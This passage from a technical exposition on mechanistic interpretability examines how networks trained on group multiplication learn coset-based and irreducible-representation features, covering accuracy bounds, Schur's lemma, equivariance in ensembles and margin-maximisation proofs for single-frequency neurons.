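The coset account is also incomplete, because it does not determine which irreps a neuron lies in. S5 has 156 subgroups but only seven irreps, and a function that is constant on cosets can mix several irreps. For example, the cosets of the ten-element symmetry group of a pentagon allow functions with parts in the sign irrep and in both five-dimensional irreps. But trained neurons for this subgroup lay in only one of the five-dimensional irreps, and which one varied from run to run. Stander and colleagues say they cannot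 explain this, but suggest that margin maximisation may be responsible.

### Vectors that a subgroup fixes

A short calculation shows how far the two descriptions overlap. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, the later version of *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, found that the neurons of S5 networks have rank-one coefficients, which gradient training also favours in theory. A feature of this kind has the form

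f(g) = ⟨x, ρ(g)y⟩

for two vectors x and y, where the brackets denote the inner product. Suppose that a subgroup H fixes y, so that ρ(h)y = y for every h in H. Then

f(gh) = ⟨x, ρ(g)ρ(h)y⟩ = ⟨x, ρ(g)y⟩ = f(g)

and f is constant on every coset gH. If H fixes x instead, f is constant on the cosets Hg.

Take S3 and the subgroup {e, (1 2)}. In the two-dimensional irrep, (1 2) flips the sign of the first coordinate, so it fixes y = (0, 1), an arrow pointing at 90°. With x = (2/√3, 0), the feature is:

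| g | e | (1 2) | (1 3) | (1 2 3) | (2 3) | (1 3 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| direction of M(g)y | 90° | 90° | 210° | 210° | 330° | 330° |
| f(g) | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The equal pairs are the three cosets of {e, (1 2)}. On the triangle, y points at corner 3, and the feature depends only on where g sends that corner.

The weight vector (2, 1, 2, 0, 1, 0) from the Fourier transform example is also of this kind. Its arrow points at 30°, along the mirror line of the swap (2 3). The weights are equal on each coset of {e, (2 3)}, with 2 on e and (2 3), 1 on (1 2) and (1 2 3), and 0 on (1 3) and (1 3 2).

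An arrow at 0° lies on none of the three mirror lines. The six matrices send it in six different directions, so for most choices of x the feature takes six different values. The feature lies in the same irrep and has rank one, but it isn't constant on the cosets of any non-trivial subgroup.

The number of independent vectors that H fixes is the average of the character χ_ρ over H. For the subgroup generated by the swap, this is (2 + 0)/2 = 1. For the subgroup of rotations, it is (2 − 1 − 1)/3 = 0, so no feature in the two-dimensional irrep can be constant on the cosets of the rotations.

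Wu and colleagues prove the converse, that a function that lies in one irrep and is constant on the cosets of H must have the form above, with a vector that H fixes. All the S5 networks they examined fit both descriptions. The matrix-multiplication account doesn't explain why the networks learn vectors that H fixes, nor does the coset account explain why the functions they learn each lie in one irrep.

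### How the neurons fit together

Wu and colleagues object that both accounts describe single neurons better than they describe the whole computation. They note that the matrix-multiplication account leaves the ReLU step unexplained, and they point to three gaps in the coset account. First, many choices of weights make the sum vanish on the diagonal, but some of them would also make it nearly vanish elsewhere, which would ruin the test. Second, requiring the output weights to be lower on one coset does not determine most of their values. Third, the account omits the bias, a constant that the network adds to each answer's score, which is often large in the trained networks.

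Their own explanation starts from the positions that a fixed vector can reach. On S3, the arrow at 90° has three possible positions, and every M(g) permutes them. Wu and colleagues call a finite set of vectors that the irrep permutes a ρ-set. For the standard irrep of S5 the smallest useful ρ-set has five vectors, one for each object. Every pair of vectors p and q from the set has a neuron with the weights

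u(a) = ⟨p, ρ(a)x⟩

v(b) = −⟨x, ρ(b)q⟩

w(c) = −⟨p, ρ(c)q⟩

up to scale, and x is the same for all pairs. If the inner products of x with the five vectors are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, then the pair p = 1, q = 5 gives exactly the neuron in the table above. The new finding is that all 25 neurons use the same list of numbers, and that the same vectors p and q determine the output weights.

The shared x makes the sum over neurons simplify. The irrep permutes the set, so one can replace p by ρ(a)p and q by ρ(b⁻¹)q throughout, which only reorders the terms. The total score becomes

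score(c) = −Σ ⟨p, ρ(a⁻¹cb⁻¹)q⟩ ReLU(⟨x, p − q⟩)

where the sum runs over all pairs. The inputs now enter only through a⁻¹cb⁻¹, which is the identity exactly when c = ab. Replacing a with ga and b with bh therefore moves every score from c to gch, just as it moves the right answers in the multiplication table. Wu and colleagues call this bi-equivariance. Nothing in the network's design enforces it, so the network must acquire it in training.

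For the five-vector set one can see directly why the right answer wins. Write π for the permutation a⁻¹cb⁻¹ and x₁, ..., x₅ for the list of inner products. Then

score(c) = constant − Σⱼ ReLU(x_π(j) − xⱼ)

If c = ab, π moves nothing and there is no penalty. Otherwise, if the five values are all different, π moves at least one object to a place with a larger value, so the penalty is positive. With the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, the right answer scores 8. A wrong answer scores 6 if π swaps two neighbours in the list, and 0 if π swaps the two ends.

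The standard character has the same value on all these swaps, so it can't reproduce the scores exactly. In this example it accounts for 53% of their variance. Chughtai and colleagues found an average of 61% in their own S5 networks and attributed the unexplained variance to the ReLU. But the character would leave much of the variance unexplained even if a circuit of this kind worked perfectly. The circuit never forms the matrix ρ(ab) as an intermediate step, so it is closer to the coset algorithm, though describing its weights requires the irrep.

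### Accuracy bounds as a test of an explanation

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by asking how much accuracy each could guarantee. Their program works in four steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised copy of the trained network that follows it exactly.
2. Compute a lower bound on the margin by which the idealised network prefers the right answer.
3. Compute an upper bound on how far the real network's scores can depart from the idealised ones.
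4. Count the input pairs for which the margin is larger than the possible departure. The real network must be right on all of these.

Running the network on every pair gives its exact accuracy but takes time proportional to |G|³ for a fixed number of neurons. A good explanation should allow a faster check. If the idealised network is bi-equivariant, its margin is the same for every pair, so checking one pair is enough, and the whole procedure takes time proportional to |G|².

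On 100 networks trained on S5, running every input pair through the network took 2.20 seconds on average and confirmed an accuracy of 100%. Computing a bound from the ρ-set explanation took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 50.4% on average. The bound was near 100% for about half the networks and zero for most of the others. Wu and colleagues found by inspection that the explanation did not hold in 45 networks, either because x varied between neurons or because some pairs p, q were missing. For the other 55, the bound averaged 91.7%. The explanation failed for a similar share of networks trained on S4, 48%, but for 78% of those trained on A5.

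The accuracy guarantee from the coset explanation was 0% in every case. This is weaker evidence against the explanation than it seems, because it leaves many weights unspecified and the program had to assume the worst about each. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of these assumptions may have been more pessimistic than necessary. Although a high bound strongly supports an explanation, a bound of zero may mean only that the explanation was translated poorly into a proof.

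Wu and colleagues were more critical of the causal tests that Stander and colleagues had used to support the coset account. In these tests, researchers change a trained network in a specific way and check whether its performance responds as predicted. Wu and colleagues repeated the tests on networks trained to add modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, Z₅₃ has no subgroups other than {0} and itself, so these networks cannot be using cosets to add.

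| Change to the network | S5: accuracy | S5: loss | Z₅₃: accuracy | Z₅₃: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 99.99% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.55% | 0.071 |
| swap left and right embeddings | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| reverse the sign of both | 100% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.69% | 0.066 |
| reverse the sign of the left one only | 0% | 22.4 | 0% | 17.2 |
| replace ReLU by absolute value | 100% | 3.7 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
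| add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 0.029 | 49.8% | 1.79 |
| add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 0.0021 | 83.2% | 0.78 |

Each intervention affects S5 and Z₅₃ networks in the same direction, though the Z₅₃ networks start with a higher loss because they trained for less time. The most striking result for S5 was that absolute values work better than the ReLU the network trained with, which Stander and colleagues thought only cosets could explain. Wu and colleagues point out that ReLU(t) = (t + |t|)/2, and that the t/2 terms cancel when summed over the circuit. Switching to |t| therefore roughly doubles all the scores, which lowers the loss of any network that already gets nearly everything right. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but passing them is only weak evidence for it over other accounts.

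### Approximate cosets in modular addition

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* loosens the definition of a coset, which extends the coset account to groups that seemed to have too few subgroups for it, such as Z₅₃.

The starting point is the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which implies that a number modulo 15 is determined by its remainders modulo 3 and modulo 5. For example, the sum of 9 and 14 has remainder 2 modulo 3, which puts it in the coset {2, 5, 8, 11, 14}, and remainder 3 modulo 5, which puts it in {3, 8, 13}. The only number in both is 8, so that is the sum modulo 15. Cosine features can carry this information because, on Z₁₅, a cosine of frequency 5 depends only on the remainder modulo 3, and one of frequency 3 depends only on the remainder modulo 5.

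When n is prime, a cosine of non-zero frequency can't be constant on a coset of a non-trivial subgroup, but it can be nearly constant on a set that resembles one. On Z₁₁₂, a cosine of frequency 14 equals 1 on the subgroup of the 14 multiples of 8. Z₁₁₃ has no such subgroup, but the cosine of frequency 14 still has 14 peaks, spaced about 8.07 apart, and it is at least 0.925 at the whole number nearest each peak. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* treats the elements on which a neuron is positive as an approximate coset. In this account, the network finds the sum by intersecting approximate cosets from several frequencies, and the number of frequencies it needs grows only logarithmically with n.

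The paper presents this as an abstract algorithm that different circuits can carry out, and reports that approximate cosets describe all the architectures it tested. Two such circuits have the names "clock" and "pizza". The clock multiplies sines and cosines, as in the work of Nanda and colleagues. The pizza adds two waves and relies on the identity

cos(ωa + φ) + cos(ωb + φ) = 2 cos(ω(a − b)/2) cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ)

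As Wu and colleagues explain, the pizza algorithm's scores keep an unwanted factor |cos(ω(a − b)/2)|. When this factor is close to zero, the frequency ω contributes almost nothing, so the network has to use other frequencies as well. The pizza and clock algorithms both have single-frequency weights, so we can't tell from such weights alone which of the two the network uses.

The approximate version of the coset account covers more cases but rules out less. Every cosine is positive on about half of Zₙ and has evenly spaced peaks, so any neuron with a single frequency automatically has an approximate coset. The account goes beyond the irrep description only in its claim about how frequencies combine and how many a network needs.

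### Groups where coset features run out

Some groups have plenty of subgroups, but coset features are still impossible in an important irrep. The smallest is the quaternion group Q8, which consists of ±1, ±i, ±j and ±k with i² = j² = k² = ijk = −1. Every element other than 1 and −1 has square −1, so every non-trivial subgroup contains −1. Q8 has four one-dimensional irreps and one two-dimensional irrep, which cannot be written with real matrices. In the two-dimensional irrep, −1 acts as minus the identity matrix, so any vector y fixed by a non-trivial subgroup satisfies y = −y and must be zero.

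A feature that is constant on the cosets of a non-trivial subgroup of Q8 has the same value at c and −c. Output weights of this kind give c and −c equal scores, so they can't separate the right answer from its negative. Any network that solves Q8 must therefore have some neurons that cosets of non-trivial subgroups don't describe.

In June 2026 an independent researcher posted two write-ups of what appears to be one growing experiment on larger groups of this sort. It compares the dihedral group of order 104, the symmetries of a polygon with 52 corners, with the dicyclic group of the same order. A reflection s in the dihedral group satisfies s² = e, while the corresponding element of the dicyclic group satisfies s² = z, where z is the half-turn. Both groups have four one-dimensional and 25 two-dimensional irreps, and their character tables are identical, so no measurement based on characters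 alone can distinguish them. But the dihedral group has 53 subgroups of order two, while the dicyclic group has one. Also, 13 of the dicyclic group's two-dimensional irreps cannot be written with real matrices.

The researcher trained small transformers on 40% of each table, with 138 runs per group. The dihedral group was easier to learn, with 129 runs generalising after a median of 18,500 epochs, compared with 112 runs and 37,700 epochs for the dicyclic group. In a one-hidden-layer network, with 31 runs per group, the average was about 5,700 epochs for the dihedral group and 15,800 for the dicyclic group. Neither account of the finished circuit predicts this difference in speed. The difference may also depend on the size of the network, since the two groups took about equally long in four runs each at four times the width.

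The coset test compared how well a simple classifier could read the coset of ab from the network's internal state and from the irreps the network used. On average, the classifier did no better with the internal state for either group. This doesn't count against cosets, because a coset feature lies in the irreps that the network uses, so the irreps should contain the same information whichever account is right. The test also covered only seven subgroups, all of them normal (their left and right cosets coincide), whereas the circuits that Stander and colleagues describe on S5 rely mostly on subgroups that are not normal.

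A third measurement compared how well full matrices and characters explain the scores. The improvement from using full matrices averaged 6.3% of the variance for the dihedral group and 3.8% for the dicyclic group in 105 matched pairs of runs (p = 0.0019). The earlier write-up, with 27 pairs, reported no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.25), and the researcher had expected the larger effect in the dicyclic group. The result is worth following up, but it covers only one pair of groups and its direction is unexplained, so it doesn't decide between the accounts.

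The same pair of groups would allow a sharper test. In each of the 13 irreps that cannot be real, z acts as minus the identity, so a subgroup that contains z fixes no non-zero vector there. The only non-trivial subgroup without z has order 13, and it fixes non-zero vectors in just one of the 13 irreps. If neurons learned any of the other twelve, no coset of a non-trivial subgroup would describe their features. In the dicyclic group of order 128, every non-trivial subgroup contains z, so the same is true of every irrep that cannot be real. As with Q8, a network could learn that group's full table only by using such features.

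## Does symmetry alone force irreducible features?

The claim that networks "learn irreps" can mean three things. The first is that every weight vector is a sum of parts that each lie in one irrep. This is a theorem about functions on a group and holds for random weights as well as trained ones, so it predicts nothing about training. The other two are predictions. One is that each neuron uses a single irrep, which could easily have been false, since a random weight vector on S5 has a part in all seven irreps. The other is that particular irreps appear, such as the standard and sign irreps in the main S5 network of Chughtai and colleagues.

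A natural explanation for single-irrep neurons is that the task is symmetric and irreps are the smallest pieces of a symmetric space. This explanation rests on Schur's lemma.

### What Schur's lemma gives

Suppose a group acts on a space V through an irrep ρ and on a space W through an irrep σ. A linear map T from V to W is equivariant if Tρ(g) = σ(g)T for every g, so that it makes no difference whether one applies the symmetry before or after T. Schur's lemma has two parts:

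- T is either zero or invertible, and it can be invertible only if ρ and σ are equivalent.
- If V = W and ρ = σ, then over the complex numbers T is a multiple of the identity.

For the first part, note that the vectors T sends to zero form a subspace that every ρ(g) preserves. Since ρ is irreducible, this subspace is either everything or zero. The same argument applies to the set of outputs of T. For the second part, T has some eigenvalue λ. The map T − λI is also equivariant and it is not invertible, so it must be zero. (Over the real numbers, as *Revisiting Multi-Permutation Equivariance through the Lens of Irreducible Representations* (2024) points out, an irrep can have a two- or four-dimensional space of equivariant maps to itself.)

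*Improving fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks* (2026) illustrates the idea with the smallest possible case, the swap of two coordinates. The swap fixes (1, 1) and negates (1, −1), so the plane splits into two lines that carry inequivalent irreps. A matrix that commutes with the swap must have rows (p, q) and (q, p). It sends (1, 1) to (p + q)(1, 1) and (1, −1) to (p − q)(1, −1), so it cannot mix the two lines for any p and q.

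An equivariant map can mix copies of the same irrep. *A tradeoff between universality of equivariant models and learnability of symmetries* (2022) gives the general form of such a map, which is a table of scalars for each irrep. Each scalar sets how much of one input copy goes into one output copy. Under left shifts, the functions on a group contain d copies of each d-dimensional irrep. A 6 × 6 matrix acting on functions on S3 therefore has 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 free numbers, rather than 36, if it commutes with left shifts. If it also commutes with right shifts, it has three, one for each irrep.

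Schur's lemma covers only linear maps, and a network needs a nonlinear step. Squaring both coordinates commutes with the swap, but it sends (1, −1) to (1, 1), from one irrep to the other. ReLU sends (1, −1) to (1, 0), which has equal components in the two irreps. *Equivariant neural networks and piecewise linear representation theory* (2024) studies maps like ReLU and finds that Schur's lemma fails for them.

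### When symmetric data determine the features

In some settings, the lemma does predict what a learning method will find. One example is learning from measurements at n positions around a ring. Their covariance matrix records how strongly each pair of measurements varies together. If the data are shift-invariant, the entry for positions i and j depends only on i − j modulo n, so the matrix commutes with every shift. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026) proves that the discrete Fourier basis diagonalises any such matrix.

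For example, suppose there are six positions, each measurement has variance 2, neighbours have covariance 1, and all other pairs have covariance 0. The eigenvalue at frequency k is 2 + 2 cos(πk/3):

| Frequency | 0 | 1 and 5 | 2 and 4 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Principal component analysis, which finds the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, must return waves on these data. The matrix entries determine only the order of the waves.

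Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models assign to words, come close to this ideal. In a simple model of how they form, the embedding consists of the leading eigenvectors of a matrix that records how often words occur near each other. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, used this to explain why the embeddings of the months lie on circles. How often two months occur together depends mostly on how far apart they are in the calendar. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extended the result to any finite group. If the matrix is invariant under the group, the entries of the embeddings are matrix entries of the group's irreps.

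Storan and colleagues tested this on the 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales. Musical transposition and inversion act on these chords as the dihedral group of order 24, and a matrix with exactly that symmetry accounts for 82% of the variance in the matrix from the chorales. The leading plane of the chord embeddings had 95.8% of its weight in one two-dimensional irrep, compared with about 17% expected by chance.

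This argument needs a matrix whose eigenvalues differ. If the six measurements on the ring were independent, the covariance matrix would be a multiple of the identity. It would still be symmetric, but every vector would be an eigenvector, including spikes as well as waves. The inputs of the group composition task are almost exactly like this. They are one-hot and every element occurs equally often, so all vectors whose entries add up to zero share one eigenvalue. Pairing an input with the answer doesn't reveal the group's structure either, because any two of a, b and ab are independent when a and b are uniformly random. The structure appears only in all three together. Storan and colleagues likewise distinguish their setting, where text happens to have a symmetry, from networks trained on a group operation.

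### Symmetric tasks, asymmetric solutions

Replacing x with −x leaves the equation x² = 4 and its set of solutions, {2, −2}, unchanged, but it changes each individual solution. The same can happen with trained networks. If a network solves the composition task, then replacing u(a) with u(ga), v(b) with v(bh) and w(c) with w(gch) in every neuron produces another network that solves it, because the new network gives c the score that the old one gave gch on the inputs ga and bh. The set of solutions is therefore symmetric, but this doesn't determine what any one solution looks like.

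In *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, Gerken and Kessel (2024) study networks that start from different random weights and train on a dataset containing every symmetric copy of each example. In the limit of infinitely many, infinitely wide networks, the average prediction is exactly equivariant throughout training, even on inputs unlike the training data, although the individual networks are not equivariant. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) obtains a related result by following the distribution of the weights, which stays symmetric during training if it starts symmetric.

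For group composition, this means that a run is as likely to end with the weights u as with any shift of u. Schur's lemma then applies to averages over runs, but these averages contain very little information about single neurons. On S3, if every run produced neurons with a unit spike at a random element, the average of the matrix uuᵀ would be one sixth of the identity. The average would be the same if each neuron instead lay in a single irrep, chosen with probability 1/6, 1/6 or 4/6 according to the size of its block, and shifted at random on both sides.

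### A solution with every frequency in every neuron

The lookup table of spikes, with two neurons for each pair (a, b), makes the point concrete. For addition modulo p, Morwani and colleagues give the two neurons these weights:

| | u | v | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| first neuron | 1 at a | 1 at b | 1/4 at a + b |
| second neuron | 1 at a | −1 at b | −1/4 at a + b |

All other weights are zero. The two outputs cancel unless the inputs are exactly a and b, so the right answer scores 1 and every other answer scores 0.

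The Fourier coefficients of a spike have the same size at all p frequencies, so these neurons are as far as possible from using a single frequency. The construction works for any table of answers, including a random one, because it doesn't use addition.

This network needs 2p² neurons, or 25,538 for p = 113, while Morwani and colleagues build a single-frequency solution with 4(p − 1), or 448. But rejecting the larger network for its size requires a principle of economy, which is separate from symmetry.

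The lookup table is also completely symmetric. Relabelling the inputs and outputs maps the two neurons for one pair to the two neurons for another, so it only reorders the neurons and leaves the network's function unchanged. The network therefore has the bi-equivariance that Wu and colleagues found in trained S5 networks. So even a proof that training always leads to a symmetric network would not show that each neuron lies in a single irrep, because the symmetry can act by exchanging neurons.

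*A Classification of G-Invariant Shallow Neural Networks* (Agrawal and Ostrowski, 2022) proves that this exchange is the general rule for real ReLU networks with one hidden layer and a single output that the group leaves unchanged. Once redundant neurons are removed, each group element must permute the remaining ones, possibly with changes of sign. In a symmetric family of neurons that cannot be split into smaller ones, the weights are g₁w, g₂w, ..., the images of one vector w under the group, and all the neurons have the same output weight up to sign conventions. The largest of these families have one neuron per group element, and in them w can be almost any vector. For example, a network could copy an arbitrary template to every position on a ring and add up the responses.

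### Invariant networks whose weights must be irreps

With stronger assumptions, one can prove that weights are irreps. Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues (2023), in *Harmonics of Learning*, do this for a different task. The input is a whole signal x on the group, one number for each element, and the network must give the same output for x and for every shift of x. They make two further assumptions about the network:

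- Shifting the input has the same effect as shifting the weights the opposite way. This holds whenever the first layer takes weighted sums of the input.
- The function determines the weights of each neuron up to a unitary factor. That is, if two sets of weights give the same function, and each neuron has weights of the same length in both, then the two versions of each neuron differ only by a unitary matrix. For an abelian group, this is a complex number of size 1.

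For an abelian group the proof takes four steps:

1. The output doesn't change when the input shifts, so shifting the weights W by g gives the same function.
2. The shifted weights must therefore equal ρ(g)W for some complex number ρ(g) of size 1.
3. Shifting by h and then by g is the same as shifting by gh, so ρ(gh) = ρ(g)ρ(h), and ρ is a one-dimensional irrep.
4. Comparing the entries at the identity gives W(g⁻¹) = W(e)ρ(g), so each neuron's weight vector is the complex conjugate of ρ, which is also an irrep, times a constant.

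On Zₙ, the weights must be a constant times e^(−2πikg/n) for some frequency k. Marchetti and colleagues give only the k = 1 case as an example, but the theorem allows any k. For non-abelian groups, each neuron has a d × d matrix for every group element. If a neuron's matrices span the space of all d × d matrices, the theorem shows that each one is a fixed matrix times the inverse of the corresponding matrix of a d-dimensional irrep.

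The theorem doesn't determine which irrep each neuron uses. Marchetti and colleagues settle that by also assuming that the weights as a whole are orthonormal up to scale. Every irrep must then appear exactly once, and the first layer is the full Fourier transform of the group, up to a fixed factor in each neuron.

Such weights contain the whole multiplication table. If each neuron's matrix at the identity element is the identity matrix, one can multiply the matrices for g and h neuron by neuron and look for the group element whose matrices match the result. For Z₃, write ω = e^(2πi/3). The weights at element 1 are (1, ω², ω), and squaring each entry gives (1, ω, ω²), which are the weights at element 2. So 1 + 1 = 2. (For non-abelian groups the match is hg instead of gh, which only transposes the table.)

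Marchetti and colleagues prove that the method still works when invariance and orthonormality are only approximate. They also trained networks on pairs of signals that differed by an unknown shift and recovered the multiplication tables of Z₆, Z₂ × Z₂ × Z₂ and S3. With noise in the data, they still recovered the table in most of the 20 runs up to a noise level of about half a standard deviation, above which performance fell sharply.

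These experiments provide limited evidence about ordinary training. The networks had neurons whose dimensions matched the group's irreps, and the training objective penalized weights that were not orthonormal. Without that penalty, a network could satisfy the invariance condition by using the trivial irrep in every neuron.

### Which assumption does the work

The crucial assumption is that the function determines each neuron separately, because it forbids shifts from exchanging neurons. A simple case shows why this is so restrictive. Suppose an invariant network on Zₙ computes

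f(x) = a₁|W₁x|² + a₂|W₂x|² + ... + aₙ|Wₙx|²

with orthonormal weight vectors W₁, ..., Wₙ. This is a quadratic function of x, and invariance means that its matrix commutes with every shift, like the covariance matrix on the ring. The weight vectors give the eigenvectors of this matrix, and the coefficients aᵢ are its eigenvalues. If all the coefficients differ, each eigenvector spans a line that every shift preserves, so it must be a Fourier mode. If all the coefficients are 1, f(x) is just the squared length of x, and spikes compute it as well as waves do.

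Marchetti and colleagues therefore assume distinct, nonzero coefficients when they extend the theorem to deep networks. They note that almost every choice of coefficients satisfies this. The assumption is reasonable for coefficients chosen at random, but it excludes the families of networks that Agrawal and Ostrowski describe. Those networks achieve invariance by exchanging neurons, which must have equal output weights.

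The complex weights matter for the same reason. On Z₄, a complex neuron with weights (1, i, −1, −i) and a real input computes

|Wx|² = (x₀ − x₂)² + (x₁ − x₃)²

A real network needs two neurons for this, and a shift by one position exchanges them. If every real neuron had to keep the same weights, up to a factor of ±1, under all shifts, only constant and alternating weights would be possible, which would rule out the cosines found in trained networks. In the quadratic example, the argument works if the sine and cosine of each frequency share a coefficient and different frequencies have different coefficients. Marchetti and colleagues list the extension to real weights as an open direction.

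Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, contrasts this theorem with group multiplication, where several algorithms fit the training data equally well and researchers can learn which one training has produced only by inspecting the network. Symmetry determines the list of irreps, but the lookup table is fully symmetric and does not use them one at a time. Ruling it out requires a further principle that ranks the solutions. Morwani and colleagues propose the margin, which is smaller for the lookup table than for the best single-frequency network.

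## Why does the largest margin select single irreducible representations?

A network's margin is the smallest gap, over all input pairs (a, b), between the score of the right answer ab and the highest score of any wrong answer. Morwani and colleagues argue that training with a weak penalty on large weights favours the largest possible margin. They prove that, for certain groups, each neuron in a network with the largest margin lies in a single irrep.

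Margins are comparable only between networks whose weights have the same overall size. A neuron's output (u_a + v_b)² w has degree three in the weights, so doubling all the weights multiplies every score, and hence the margin, by eight. Morwani and colleagues therefore fix a norm of the weights at 1.

### Weak regularisation and the margin

The training objective in this argument is the average cross-entropy loss plus a penalty λ‖θ‖^r, where θ is all the weights, λ sets the penalty's strength and r is a fixed power. *Regularization Matters* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proved that as λ shrinks to zero, the margin of the best solution, after rescaling its weights to norm 1, approaches the largest margin that any network of the same design can have at that norm. The result holds for any norm and any network whose scores scale as a fixed power of the weights.

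A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the weights have norm N, and the network would have margin m if one rescaled it to norm 1. The actual gap on the hardest input is then N³m. When the weights are large, the hardest inputs dominate the loss, which is roughly exp(−N³m). With r = 3, the objective is about

exp(−N³m) + λN³

and its minimum over N is (λ/m)(1 + ln(m/λ)). This decreases as m grows, as long as m is larger than λ. For very small λ, a network with twice the margin can reach an objective not much more than half as large. The penalty has to be weak because a strong one would keep the weights small, and the loss would then depend on all the gaps instead of mainly on the smallest.

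### A norm that fits the network

Morwani and colleagues use the L₂,₃ norm. Let s be the ordinary length of a neuron, taken over all the entries of u, v and w together. The norm of the network is

(s₁³ + s₂³ + ...)^(1/3)

The cube in the L₂,₃ norm matches the degree of the network. A neuron of length s contributes s³ times as much to the scores as the same neuron scaled to length 1. Replacing a neuron with eight copies of half its length therefore changes neither the scores nor the L₂,₃ norm. Under the ordinary norm, which adds up squared lengths, the eight copies would have twice the original's total. The ordinary norm thus penalises spreading a computation over many neurons, while the L₂,₃ norm neither penalises nor rewards it. The proof relies on this property to combine neurons freely.

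The matching norm depends on the activation. A ReLU neuron has degree two in its weights, so its matching norm is the ordinary L₂ norm. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) applies the same method to sums of more than two numbers. With three inputs and a cubic activation, the neurons have degree four, so the matching norm is L₂,₄.

### The certificate pair

The margin is a minimum over many inputs, so it is awkward to maximise directly. Morwani and colleagues treat the problem as a game. One player chooses a network θ of norm at most 1, and the other chooses a probability distribution q over the input pairs. The first player tries to maximise the average gap under q, and the second tries to minimise it.

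A certificate pair is a network θ* and a distribution q* that are each optimal against the other:

- Among all networks of norm at most 1, θ* has the largest average gap under q*.
- Among all distributions, q* gives θ* its smallest average gap. This means that q* puts all its probability on inputs where the gap of θ* is as small as it gets.

If such a pair exists, θ* has the largest margin of all. For any other network θ,

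margin of θ ≤ average gap of θ under q* ≤ average gap of θ* under q* = margin of θ*

The first step holds because an average is never below the minimum, and the others follow from the two conditions. If θ also has the largest margin, both inequalities must be equalities, so θ is also optimal against q*. One certificate therefore shows that every network with the largest margin is an optimal response to q*.

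Because the multiplication table is symmetric, Morwani and colleagues guess that q* is the uniform distribution over all |G|² pairs.

### Reducing the problem to one neuron

One could optimise each neuron alone if the gap between the right answer's score and the highest wrong score were a sum of the neurons' separate contributions. The right answer's score is such a sum, but the highest wrong score is not, because which wrong answer scores highest depends on all the neurons together.

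Morwani and colleagues replace the highest wrong score with a weighted average of the wrong scores, using fixed non-negative weights that add up to 1. An average cannot exceed the maximum, so the gap between the correct score and this average is at least as large as the true gap. This weighted gap is also a sum over neurons. A neuron of length s contributes s³ times the weighted gap of its length-1 version, and the cubes add up to at most 1. The network's weighted gap, and therefore its true gap, cannot exceed the weighted gap of the best single neuron of length 1. The network reaches this bound only if every active neuron, rescaled to length 1, has the largest possible weighted gap.

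The weighted gap is useful only if it equals the true gap for θ*. This happens when all wrong answers with positive weight tie for the highest wrong score. The remaining step is to find weights and a network of optimal neurons for which these ties occur.

### Modular addition: one frequency per neuron

For addition modulo an odd prime p, equal weights of 1/(p − 1) on the wrong answers are enough. In the expansion of (u_a + v_b)², the terms u_a² and v_b² contribute nothing to the average weighted gap. After averaging over the input that such a term ignores, every answer receives the same score from it. For the remaining term 2u_a v_b w_c, the Fourier transform turns the average weighted gap of one neuron into

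(4p/(p − 1)) Σₖ |û(k)| |v̂(k)| |ŵ(k)| cos(φᵤ(k) + φᵥ(k) − φ_w(k))

where k runs from 1 to (p − 1)/2 and the φ's are the phases of the Fourier coefficients. No term mixes two frequencies.

The length of the neuron does not depend on the phases, so an optimal neuron has phases that make the cosine equal to 1. The sizes are more constrained. Let εₖ be the share of the neuron's squared length at frequency k. For a given share, the product of three sizes is largest when all three are equal, and it is then proportional to εₖ^(3/2). The problem becomes

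maximise Σₖ εₖ^(3/2), where the shares εₖ add up to at most 1

Because the shares ε sum to 1, and ε^(3/2) < ε for any share strictly between 0 and 1, the sum of ε^(3/2) over frequencies is at most 1. A neuron reaches this maximum only when its whole length is at one frequency. An even split between two frequencies gives 2 × (1/2)^(3/2) ≈ 0.71, and an even split between all 35 frequencies for p = 71 gives about 0.17. The power is 3/2 because the output is a product of three weights, while the constraint limits the sum of their squares.

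The theorem for modular addition says that, with at least 4(p − 1) neurons, the largest L₂,₃ margin is

√(2/27) / (√p (p − 1))

and that every network with this margin has two properties:

- Each neuron has the form u(a) = λcos(2πka/p + φᵤ), v(b) = λcos(2πkb/p + φᵥ) and w(c) = λcos(2πkc/p + φ_w), with one frequency k and one amplitude λ for all three, and with φᵤ + φᵥ = φ_w up to full turns.
- Every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 appears in at least one neuron.

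To complete the certificate, Morwani and colleagues build a network with eight neurons per frequency. The expansion of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) has four products of sines and cosines, and two neurons compute each product. Adding all the frequencies gives the right answer a score of (p − 1)/2 and every wrong answer −1/2, so all wrong answers tie on every input, as the proof requires. Morwani and colleagues print 0 instead of −1/2, which does not affect the argument.

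The second property follows from these ties. In any network with the largest margin, each score must be the sum of a term that depends only on a and b and a fixed bonus if the answer c is right. As a function of a + b − c, that bonus is a spike, which has a component at every frequency. A single-frequency neuron contributes only at its own frequency, so the network needs at least one neuron for each frequency.

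### The general group

For a non-abelian group, matrices take the place of the numbers û(k). Assume that every irrep R of the group consists of real orthogonal matrices. One can then write the input weights of a neuron as

u(g) = Σ_R Σᵢⱼ α_R,ᵢⱼ R(g)ᵢⱼ

The matrix α_R is the transpose of the Fourier coefficient û(R), multiplied by the dimension d. The matrices β_R and γ_R are defined in the same way for v and w.

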